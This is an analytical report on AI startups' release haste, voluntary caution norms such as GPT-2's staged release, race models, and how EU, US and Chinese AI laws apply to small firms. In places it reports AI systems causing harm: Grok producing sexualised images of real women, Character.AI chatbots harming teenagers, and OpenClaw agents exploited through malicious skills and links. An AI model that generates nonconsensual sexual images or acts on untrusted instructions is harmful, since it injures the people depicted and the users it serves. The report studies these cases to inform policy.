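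The evidence is much stronger for Grok. Conger and colleagues compare it with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, which hosted 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023. The comparison is imperfect, since videos take more work than images and many of the Grok pictures showed women in swimwear rather than nude. But Grok produced 1.8 million images in nine days, about 40 times as many, and often posted them where the woman and her followers would see them. People could already make fake sexual images, and Grok added to the harm by making it free and effortless on a network with hundreds of millions of users.

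There is no evidence of what the same teenagers would have done without Character.AI. Some would have used another companion app, and others might have had no such relationship. How much risk OpenClaw added is also uncertain. The malicious skills did exist, but the published figures are mostly counts of vulnerable computers, not victims.

Defences can improve, though often slowly. Kapoor and colleagues warned that AI-generated images of child abuse might overwhelm the police. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a free tool that helps vetted organisations tell generated images from real ones, so they can prioritise cases with real victims (gen-ai.news, *OpenAI wants to stop deepfakes from overwhelming child abuse tiplines*, 2026). The announcement came three years after the Internet Watch Foundation found thousands of illegal AI images on a single forum.

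The framework is an incomplete guide to whether a company should release something. It leaves out the benefits of releasing it and the downsides of withholding it, and it cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of.

### Would more time have prevented the harm?

Haste contributed most to the harm in OpenClaw's case. Outside researchers found the flaw that the malicious link exploited soon after the project attracted attention, so a security review of a few weeks would probably have found it too. Steinberger could also have checked skills from the start instead of beginning in February. More time would not have solved everything, because many users set up the agent in a way that left its controls open to the internet, as Tenable notes, and any agent that reads untrusted messages and can also run programs is hard to secure.

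ElevenLabs could have prevented much of its first week of abuse with a short delay. It listed remedies within about a day of the first reports, and Descript already required a spoken consent statement. But haste cannot explain why ElevenLabs still accepted a ticked box in 2025, two years after it had itself proposed a stronger check. Such a check makes a product less convenient, which gives a company a reason to avoid it however much time it has.

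A few more weeks of testing would have done little to protect Character.AI's users, because the harm that families describe developed over months of conversation, which a short test cannot reproduce. The danger was already public in February 2023, when Italy's data protection authority barred the chatbot Replika from using Italians' data, partly because of the risks to minors. Character.AI could have limited open-ended chat to adults at any time after that, but it waited nearly three years. Releasing the product only to adults at first and monitoring their use for a year might have prevented the deaths, but mainly by keeping children out.

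xAI had even less need for more testing. Anyone could have checked in a minute whether Grok would undress a person in a photograph, and journalists had reported in May 2025 that it would. Once X decided to restrict such edits on its own site, it took less than two weeks from India's notice. Time was evidently not the main obstacle.

Evidence also suggests that xAI wanted a permissive product. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that the company embraced sexual material to attract users and ignored warnings from its own staff. Virginia alleges that Grok's published instructions told it to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage. According to Rankin, the state calls the weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature". No court has tested these claims, and the company says it acted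 promptly against people who misused its tool. Even so, a deliberate choice fits the facts better than an oversight, because rival chatbots refused the same requests.

Scale then made that choice far more harmful. Musk posted his picture about a week after the edit button became public, and the number of images rose 14-fold afterwards. If X had first offered the button to a few thousand users, the same abuse would have appeared, but with far fewer victims.

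Closed weights would not have prevented any of the four cases. ElevenLabs, Character.AI and xAI hosted their own models and could have blocked harmful requests from the first day. OpenClaw's code was public, but most of its users used closed models, and the flaws were in the agent rather than the model. If Steinberger had offered OpenClaw only as a hosted service, he could at least have fixed the flaws for every user at once. The case for closed weights rests on abuse of models like Stable Diffusion, which people ran on their own computers.

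## Why do voluntary norms of careful release give way?

Most AI products need no approval before launch, so developers largely decide how long to test a model and who gets access first. Some have tried to make caution the norm by releasing models in stages or only to selected users, but they have often relaxed these limits once a competitor offered a similar model.

### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest version, about 8% of the full size. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. The company called the partial release an experiment and admitted that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the risks.

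Two medium-sized versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. In between, OpenAI shared the larger versions with outside researchers. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of its text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72. OpenAI took this small difference as a reason to release the full model.

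For several months, other developers were cautious too. By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had published a full-size model. Hugging Face, the Allen Institute for AI and the startup AI21 Labs had held back larger models of their own. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he would publish his copy, but decided against it after OpenAI employees and other researchers persuaded him that the norm was worth protecting even if GPT-2 itself was fairly harmless.

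Later in August, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a full-size copy of OpenAI's model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being difficult to replicate, but the students had replicated it without previous experience in language modelling. They also published their training data, which attracted new interest four years later when chatbots became popular, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

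By November other developers had released even larger models. OpenAI completed its staged release anyway, to give the field an example of one. It had found no strong evidence of misuse. This seems more likely to be because GPT-2 was never very dangerous than because the delay had worked, since the students' copy had already been public for more than two months.

In May, OpenAI justified the second stage partly by noting that many others could already train a comparable model. The argument is reasonable, but a developer that relies on it will become less cautious whenever its rivals advance, even if its own model is no safer.

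### DALL-E 2's waiting list

OpenAI was stricter with the image generator DALL-E 2, which it kept on its own servers. In spring 2022 it admitted 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, and then up to 1,000 more people a week. On 20 July it began inviting a million people from the waiting list, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022). Michigan Public (2022) reported that it was unclear whether the model would ever be fully public.

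Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022. OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL·E 37 days later, on 28 September. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) gave better safety systems as the reason. The company had watched how people used the model, strengthened its filters against sexual and violent images, and built new ways to detect misuse. The announcement did not mention competitors, but a commentator at the time, in The Algorithmic Bridge's *What You May Have Missed #3*, thought open-source rivals were an important part of the reason.

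Both explanations are probably partly right. OpenAI was already admitting people quickly in July, so the waitlist might have ended that year anyway. But keeping people away from DALL-E 2 prevented much less misuse once they could download a similar model and switch off its filter. Every week of waiting also gave customers a reason to try something else.

### Google after ChatGPT

Google showed a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 but let few outsiders use it. The engineers who founded Character.AI left Google because of this caution. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, employees asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the company had to move more conservatively than a small startup because it had more reputation to lose, according to CNBC.

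By December 2022, ChatGPT was gaining users faster than any earlier consumer app. The New York Times reported later that month that Google's managers had declared a "code red". In January 2023 the newspaper described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept and to create a "green lane" to speed up ethics reviews of products. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT's launch.

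Bloomberg reported in April that one employee who tested Bard had called it "a pathological liar", and that a manager had overruled a risk evaluation that found it was not ready. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority, and it labelled Bard an experiment. Still, the Bard case is stronger evidence of competitive pressure than the end of DALL-E 2's waiting list, because Google's plans to accept more risk became public.

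### When one release is enough

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg explain how caution can fail even if nobody is greedy or reckless. Suppose several developers all want what is best for society, and each has a model that would do more harm than good if its weights were public. None of them knows this for certain, so each estimates the benefits and harms, with some error, and publishes if the benefits seem larger. Even if most of them judge correctly and hold back, such a model still becomes public if a single developer is too optimistic.

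If each of n developers independently releases with probability p, the chance that at least one releases is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 10%, this chance is 41% for five developers and 88% for twenty. To keep the chance of any release at 10% with twenty developers, each one's probability of releasing would have to be about 0.5%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this situation give weight to what the group would decide, for example by talking to the others first or deferring to the majority. Leahy did roughly that. Gokaslan and Cohen acted on their own judgement, believing that publishing would help people counter machine-written text.

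The calculation assumes that developers decide independently, but they read the same research and watch each other. If they all made the same judgement, the chance of a release would stay at 10% however many there were. The argument also assumes that one release is enough to cause the harm. This is true of published weights, but a company that hosts its model can withdraw it. If publishing would do more good than harm, the higher chance of release is a benefit, because one bold developer can make up for excessive caution by the rest.

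The assumption that everyone has the same unselfish goal fits startups worst. A startup earns money by releasing, and one that is running out of cash may accept a risk it would otherwise reject. In that case p is higher than it would be from honest mistakes alone, and advice to consult the others will not help much.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several selfish teams racing to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety takes effort away from development, so a team's speed is its capability minus s, and the fastest team wins. Each team values winning safely at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If e is 0, the teams do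 not care who wins, and if it is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the second team lets the leader win, its expected value is s(1 − e). To overtake, it has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected value of about s − Δ. Overtaking is the better choice when s − Δ > s(1 − e), or equivalently when s > Δ/e. The leader therefore cannot choose more safety than Δ/e without losing the race.

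With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity, the winning AI has only a 20% chance of being safe. That chance rises to 40% if enmity is 0.5, and if enmity is 0.2 or below, the leader can take full precautions and still win. The leader therefore has more room for caution when its lead is larger or enmity is lower. Extra teams can also increase the danger. More surprisingly, so can information about capabilities, because a team that knows it is behind has a reason to take more risks. Public benchmarks may therefore do harm as well as good.

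The model assumes that the winner takes everything, which is too pessimistic for most startups. Several companies can make money from chatbots or image generators, so finishing second is not a catastrophe. But the assumption that teams suffer from their own disasters is too optimistic. Many of the women whom Grok's users undressed in images had never used Grok. A company that does not bear the harm it causes has less reason to prevent it. Safety measures can also make a product less convenient rather than delay its release, as with the consent check that ElevenLabs left out.

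OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 allows it to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to announce any such change, to check that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and to remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions limit how far its standards can fall, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

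### How careful are companies in practice?

Three indexes compare companies' practices: *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the AI Agent Index (Staufer, Feng and colleagues), and the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI.

| Index | Covers | How it scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
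| Foundation Model Transparency Index, December 2025 | 13 developers | One point for each of 100 items the company discloses adequately | Average 41; highest IBM with 95; lowest xAI and Midjourney with 14 |
| AI Agent Index, February 2026 | 30 agents | Records public information in 45 categories, without an overall score | No published internal safety results for 25 agents |
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | 8 developers | Experts review 35 indicators and give grades from A to F | C+ for Anthropic and OpenAI; D− for Alibaba |

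The average transparency score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The paper acknowledges that these figures exaggerate the decline, because the researchers made the criteria for several items stricter. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing how much computing and energy its training used.

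Startups are at both ends of the transparency ranking. Writer and AI21 Labs come just behind IBM, while Mistral, Midjourney and xAI are at the bottom. These five average about 37 points, and the seven companies in the middle, which include Google, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, average 36, so size explains very little. The kind of customer seems to matter more, because companies that mainly sell to other businesses scored much higher than those that sell to consumers.

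Large developers do better at publishing safety tests. Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card, a document describing abilities, risks and test results, and all four came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Those three companies also got the best grades in the AI Safety Index. But size did not guarantee a good grade, since Meta got a D, the same as the much smaller Z.ai.

All three indexes depend heavily on what companies publish, so they will underrate a startup that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing and overrate a company that fills in a long form. Wan and colleagues found that companies which wrote their own transparency reports scored considerably higher. The indexes also cover prominent developers and products, so they reveal little about the thousands of startups that build apps on rented models.

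### Companies that held back

Moonshot chose to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking before publishing its weights. The company had noticed that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose as training continued. Maier explains that Moonshot traced the increase to security-related material in the general training data and to security exercises in the reinforcement learning. The company removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

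Moonshot then tested two versions on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model had three attempts at each task to make the software run code of the model's choosing. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the improvement it would otherwise have made over Kimi K3.

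This was real restraint, since the removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed. But it may not have protected many people, because an attacker who wanted the lost ability could use DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test. These are all Moonshot's own figures. AISI later found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 in simulated attacks, which also suggests that Kimi was still good at hacking.

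AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot says it aims to avoid publishing weights that extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company says Kimi K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. A developer can follow this rule and still release ever more dangerous models, as long as a closed model reaches each new level of capability first.

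Political pressure may have contributed to Moonshot's decision. The White House had accused the company in July of using banned chips, and China proposed export controls on AI hacking tools the week before the October announcement. China's proposal came too late to explain the decision, because Moonshot had to remove the data before training, but the company could have expected a proposal like it.

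Thinking Machines, an American startup, made a similar comparison when it assessed its Inkling models, mainly asking whether their weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. But the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* says that finding no advance in dangerous abilities is important but insufficient, and that each stage should widen access only when the evidence supports it. If every developer compared its model only with those already published, each release would make the next one easier to justify.

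The leading companies have also slowed development of models or restricted access to them. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed development of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). GPT-6 Astra appeared in published comparisons by 23 October, so the slowdown probably lasted less than eleven weeks. In November the company restricted a model for cybersecurity work to vetted users, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reports. Anthropic had done the same with Claude Mythos Preview in April.

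These cases fit the race model fairly well. Anthropic could restrict Mythos Preview without immediately losing customers to an equal product because the model was so far ahead of the trend in hacking. A startup whose model resembles five others has no such lead. The companies were also restricting an unusually dangerous ability, and they could identify suitable users for it, such as organisations that defend important software. Choosing a small group of deserving users for an image editor would be much harder.

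### Does caution pay?

Many business customers ask questions before they sign a contract, which gives companies some reason to be careful. This is probably one reason companies that sell to businesses disclose more. But those companies may also have fewer secrets to protect, because most are not competing to build the best model. Disclosing information is also easier than delaying a product.

Consumers sometimes prefer the less careful option. Many users of Stable Diffusion avoided the more restricted version 2, and Abliteration's selling point is that its model rarely refuses requests. Other customers, especially parents, value safeguards but often cannot tell whether a chatbot is safe until something goes wrong.

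Insurers could reward caution by charging careful companies less, but some have tried to avoid the risk altogether. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from certain policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Exclusions don't reward good safeguards, because even careful companies lose their cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup in San Francisco, links insurance for AI agents to a safety standard and testing. It is too early to tell whether this kind of insurance changes how companies release products.

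Reputation seems to discourage conspicuous failure more than it rewards unusual care. Wan and colleagues suggest that five of the most important developers all landed in the middle of the transparency ranking because they want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. A new startup has less of a reputation to protect, and harm that happens in private, like that at Character.AI, may not damage that reputation for years.

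Investors can punish a visible mistake, but they do not always punish a lack of safeguards. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February 2023, after an advertisement showed Bard giving a wrong answer about a space telescope. Yet on 6 January 2026, while users were flooding X with sexualised images made by Grok, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. The investors may have agreed to the deal before the scandal, but they still completed it.

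## Why does the law arrive late, and which startups does it reach?

A law can require precautions that competition discourages, but legislatures usually need years to pass one. Open-weight models match closed ones on general benchmarks after about four months, so a capability may spread widely before any rule about it takes effect. Many new AI laws also bind only the largest developers, so a small startup can release a harmful product without breaking them.

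### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Legal scholars call the law's tendency to trail behind technology the pacing problem. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects essays on it. Marchant, a law professor, argues there that technology is speeding up while the law is, if anything, slowing down, because legislatures get stuck and agencies and courts work slowly. Some technologies therefore fall under outdated rules and others under none. The book's introduction adds that a regulation often describes a technology at one moment, and the wording no longer fits once the technology has changed enough.

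The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by intended use, such as screening job applicants. ChatGPT, which came out 19 months later, has no single intended use. Lawmakers therefore had to add rules for general-purpose models while they were still negotiating the Act, as Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Regulating Under Uncertainty* (2024) recounts.

Acting earlier has its own problem, which *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) calls the dilemma of control. Early on, people can easily change a technology but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this. He preferred choices that would be cheap to reverse if they proved wrong.

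How a generative AI model is released largely determines how long choices about it can be reversed. A hosted model can still be easy to change when it has millions of users, but published weights become impossible to recall before anyone has learned much about their effects.

The dilemma does not excuse every delay. The press had reported months in advance that Grok would undress women in photographs, and X could have blocked such requests at any time. The company lacked a strong enough reason to act, and a law can provide one.

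### General law applies from the first day

Some people object that there is no legal gap. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses a cloned voice, and laws on privacy, consumer protection and liability cover a new AI product from launch.

Authorities have sometimes used these laws quickly. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It relied on a privacy law the EU adopted in 2016. OpenAI blocked Italian users for about a month, then restored access with clearer privacy information and an age check. In February 2024, less than three weeks after the fake Joe Biden calls in New Hampshire, the US communications regulator confirmed that a 1991 law on automated calls covers AI-generated voices.

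The first conviction under the Take It Down Act, a 2025 US law against publishing sexual images without consent, also relied heavily on older offences. The Department of Justice announced that James Strahler, an Ohio man with more than 100 AI models on his phone, had pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, which the Act made a crime. He also admitted cyberstalking and producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, which were already crimes. A court sentenced him to 15 years in prison in September 2026, according to 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*.

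Even when a law applies to a product from its first day, courts may take years to decide how. Getty waited almost three years for a judgment in its case against Stability AI, and that judgment is now under appeal. Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI ended in a settlement, so other companies still do not know whether a court would hold them liable for what their chatbots tell teenagers.

General law also tends to be easier to enforce against a tool's user than against the company that made it. The regulator fined the political consultant behind the Biden calls $6 million (a jury acquitted him of criminal charges), but it did not fine ElevenLabs, whose software produced the voice. And these laws mostly apply after somebody has been harmed. They give a startup a reason to be careful if it expects to be sued and to survive long enough to pay, but they rarely specify what it should test before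 a release.

### How long the new laws took

The table shows the time from the first public draft or the bill's introduction to the day companies had to comply, or will have to.

| Rule | First draft | Duties apply | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures | April 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 4 months |
| California's SB 243, on companion chatbots | January 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 11 months |
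| California's SB 53, on frontier models | January 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York's RAISE Act, on frontier models | March 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 22 months |
| US Take It Down Act, duties of platforms | June 2024 | 19 May 2026 | 23 months |
| EU AI Act, transparency duties | April 2021 | 2 August 2026 | 63 months |
| EU AI Act, most high-risk systems | April 2021 | 2 December 2027 | 79 months |

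The AI Act became law in August 2024, more than three years after it was proposed, and its duties start in stages. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to label deepfakes and tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. The rules for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness, were due to start on the same day. But the technical standards for complying with them were not ready, so the EU postponed these rules with an amending law called the Digital Omnibus. The amendment came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to the law firm Cooley. Companies that had prepared on time had therefore spent money earlier than those that had gambled on a delay.

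The Omnibus also gave providers of generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to mark their output in a form that software can detect. That deadline is more than four years after Stable Diffusion's public release.

China issued rules for generative AI within months. The Library of Congress' *China* (2023) reports that the country's internet regulator published a draft in April 2023 and issued the final measures with six other government bodies on 10 July. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) states that the regulator approved the text at one of its own office meetings, so the measures did not need a vote in a legislature. The regulator could also build on the deepfake rules it had made a few months earlier.

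China's government has been much slower to pass a full AI law than to issue its interim measures. It put an AI law on its legislative plan in May 2023 (Morrison Foerster, *China*, 2023) but had not passed one by the end of 2025. Morrison Foerster also found the final measures considerably milder than the draft. Releasing a strict draft and softening it after a few weeks of comments is one way to write a rule quickly, and calling the result "interim" makes it easier to revise.

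The Take It Down Act had to pass both houses of Congress, which rarely agree on technology. ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026) traces it to a bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in 2024. The House passed it by 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. It succeeded because it dealt with one harm that almost nobody defends, the publication of nonconsensual intimate images, and because an existing agency, the FTC, could enforce it. The criminal ban on publishing these images took effect immediately, while platforms got a year to prepare.

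SB 53 passed quickly, but it was California's second attempt. The governor had vetoed a broader bill in 2024, and the California Assembly's analysis calls SB 53 "much narrower" and "very light-touch". The law requires developers to publish their safety practices but leaves most decisions about those practices to them.

Europe can also legislate quickly when a bill is already in progress. The Commission had proposed the Omnibus in November 2025 for other reasons. After the Grok scandal, lawmakers added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, less than a year after X added Grok's edit button.

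These cases suggest that how quickly a law arrives depends at least as much on how narrow its subject is as on the political system. Broad laws take longer because they give more people something to lose and contain more definitions that a new product can make outdated. Even the fastest rule in the table took about as long as open-weight models now take to catch up with closed ones.

### Enforcement of the Take It Down Act

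A law can take effect without changing what companies do. The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove any intimate image, real or AI-made, that was published without consent, along with known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) began enforcing this duty on 19 May 2026. It had written to 15 large companies, including X, the week before. It also opened a website for complaints.

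The next day the FTC warned 12 "nudify" websites, which remove the clothes from people in photographs, that they had no process for removal requests. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026) reports a maximum penalty of $53,088 per violation. In September the FTC was still telling victims how to complain, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). It does not seem to have sued a platform under the Act yet.

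The Act covers services that mainly provide a forum for material from users, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It may therefore not cover a website that only generates an image and hands it to the customer, although the FTC's letters imply that the agency thinks it covers the nudify sites. Even where the Act applies, the platform's duty starts only when a victim finds the image and asks for its removal. For the women whose pictures Grok altered in public, removal within 48 hours would have been too late to stop their followers from seeing the images.

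### Thresholds of computing and revenue

Lawmakers who worry about burdening startups often exempt companies below a certain size. The EU instead starts with the amount of computing used to train a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its developer must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must then also test for serious dangers, report incidents and secure the model's weights.

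SB 53 and the RAISE Act both set their threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations used in training a model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Most of the duties in SB 53 apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Smaller developers above the computing threshold have lighter duties, such as publishing a report on each new frontier model and telling the state about serious safety incidents.

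An H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training. At the current rental price of $3.92 an hour, reaching each threshold costs approximately:

| Training operations | Chip rental | What starts there |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | $270,000 | EU duties for general-purpose models |
| 10²⁵ | $27 million | EU duties for systemic risk |
| 10²⁶ | $270 million | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |

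A well-funded startup can therefore reach the lowest EU threshold by training one serious model, but only a handful of companies in the world can afford to reach the American one.

The amount of computing used to train a model is a convenient test because the developer knows it before training ends, but it is a poor measure of danger. Kimi K2.5 scored almost as well as GPT-5, yet its estimated training computing is below both the EU's systemic-risk threshold and the American threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the EU threshold as a systemic risk, but only if it knows about the model.

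Progress in training methods makes this worse. If developers need a sixth as much computing each year for the same ability, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 3 × 10²⁴ in two years. A fixed threshold would then cover the first company to reach a dangerous ability but miss most of those that follow. SB 53 at least requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year.

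Under the revenue test, a startup that raises billions of dollars and trains a frontier model escapes most of SB 53 if it sells almost nothing. New York's original law would have covered such a startup, because it defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models, according to Mondaq. Amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 replaced this test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). They also gave the state's financial regulator broad power to write further rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), so New York could still diverge from California.

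### Relief for small firms and open models

The EU gives small companies few exemptions but makes many of their duties lighter. They can file simpler documentation and get priority access to "sandboxes", where they test a product under a regulator's supervision. The Omnibus extended several of these benefits to companies with up to about 750 employees.

Small firms also face lower fines. The maximum for a banned practice is normally €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for a small firm it is the lower of the two. A startup with a turnover of €1 million could pay at most €70,000. That might be less than it earned from the banned product, so the power to order a product off the market probably matters more than the fine.

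Developers of open models do not have to write the technical documentation for regulators and customers, unless the model poses a systemic risk. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. This exemption applies only if the licence is genuinely free. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 would probably not qualify, because it requires large hosting companies to have a separate agreement.

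The EU requires less paperwork from developers who publish their model's weights, even though they can't undo the release, because outsiders can inspect an open model for themselves. This is a sensible reason to require less documentation, but it doesn't address misuse. A model can be quite dangerous in one respect, such as making fake nudes, even if its training used far fewer than 10²⁵ operations, the threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk.

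### Rules that depend on the product

California's SB 243 applies to anyone who offers people in the state a companion chatbot, meaning one that can sustain a human-like relationship with a user. It has no computing or revenue threshold, but it exempts customer service bots and certain others.

The operator must make clear that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. It must also have a published procedure for dealing with suicidal users. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and it must take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

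These duties respond directly to the harm at Character.AI. Their weakness is that the extra protections for minors apply only if the company "knows" a user is a minor. A teenager who enters a false age gets only the general protections unless the company has other information about their age.

China's measures also apply to companies of any size. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not models a company develops for its own use (Conventus Law, 2023). A service that could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. For a public chatbot, this works much like a licence. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to everyone only at the end of August 2023, after it received approval.

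Cooley explains that a provider breaks the EU's new ban on sexual images by selling a system intended for making them. A provider also breaks the ban if its system foreseeably and repeatably makes such images without significant technical modification, and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this. A startup cannot avoid the ban by describing its product as a general image editor. But someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model to make such images has probably modified it significantly, so the original developer may not be responsible.

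### Three imagined startups

Suppose three startups, Trainer, Adapter and Renter, each have little revenue and have users in California, New York and the EU. Trainer builds an image model from scratch, publishes the weights under a free licence and also offers the model on a website. It uses as much computing as Alibaba did for Z-Image, 314,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 4.5 × 10²³ operations. Adapter fine-tunes Trainer's model to sell portraits of its customers. The fine-tuning takes 984 GPU-hours on older chips, as in *UniDG*, or about 4 × 10²⁰ operations. Renter trains nothing and builds a companion chatbot for teenagers and adults on another company's API.

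| Rule | Trainer | Adapter | Renter |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Yes, in the lighter form for open models | No | No |
| EU duties for systemic risk | No | No | No |
| EU transparency duties | Yes, must mark generated images | Yes, must mark generated images | Yes, must disclose that the chatbot is AI and mark its output |
| EU ban on sexual images without consent | Yes | Yes | Only if the chatbot makes images or audio |
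| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | No | No |
| SB 243 | No | No | Yes |
| Take It Down Act, duties of platforms | Only if users share images on its site | Only if users share images on its site | Only if users share images on its site |

Adapter avoids the duties for general-purpose models because the Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as its developer only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For Trainer's model, the limit would be about 1.5 × 10²³ operations, roughly 350 times what Adapter uses. The rule is fair to Adapter, which cannot document training it did not do. But a few hundred GPU-hours are more than enough to remove a model's refusals, so the amount of computing is a poor measure of whether a modification is harmless.

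Renter spends the least on computing and has the most specific obligations. That seems right, because the harm at Character.AI came from the kind of product and the age of its users. SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the two laws that American politicians and companies have argued about most, don't apply to any of the three.

General law applies to all of these startups. For example, if Adapter lies about what it does with customers' photographs, the FTC can pursue it for deception without needing an AI-specific law.

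### What compliance costs a small firm

There is little direct evidence of what AI laws cost startups, because the most demanding duties have not yet taken effect. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. The consultants' study behind that assessment estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

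At the lower estimate, setting up such a system would use up about four months of salaries for a five-person team that costs about $12,000 a week. A large company would pay a similar amount but spread it over many more products. This is the best argument for relief based on size. However, the figures are forecasts from before ChatGPT, and they concern high-risk AI. A startup that makes product photos or a writing assistant would not need to set up such a system.

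Better evidence comes from the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel studied apps in Google's store and found that about a third left the market when the law took effect, and that the number of new apps then fell by half. A law can therefore deter small developers on a large scale. The loss to users is harder to measure, because some of the missing apps may have been among the worst at handling personal data, but the researchers concluded that the fall in new apps deprived consumers of useful products.

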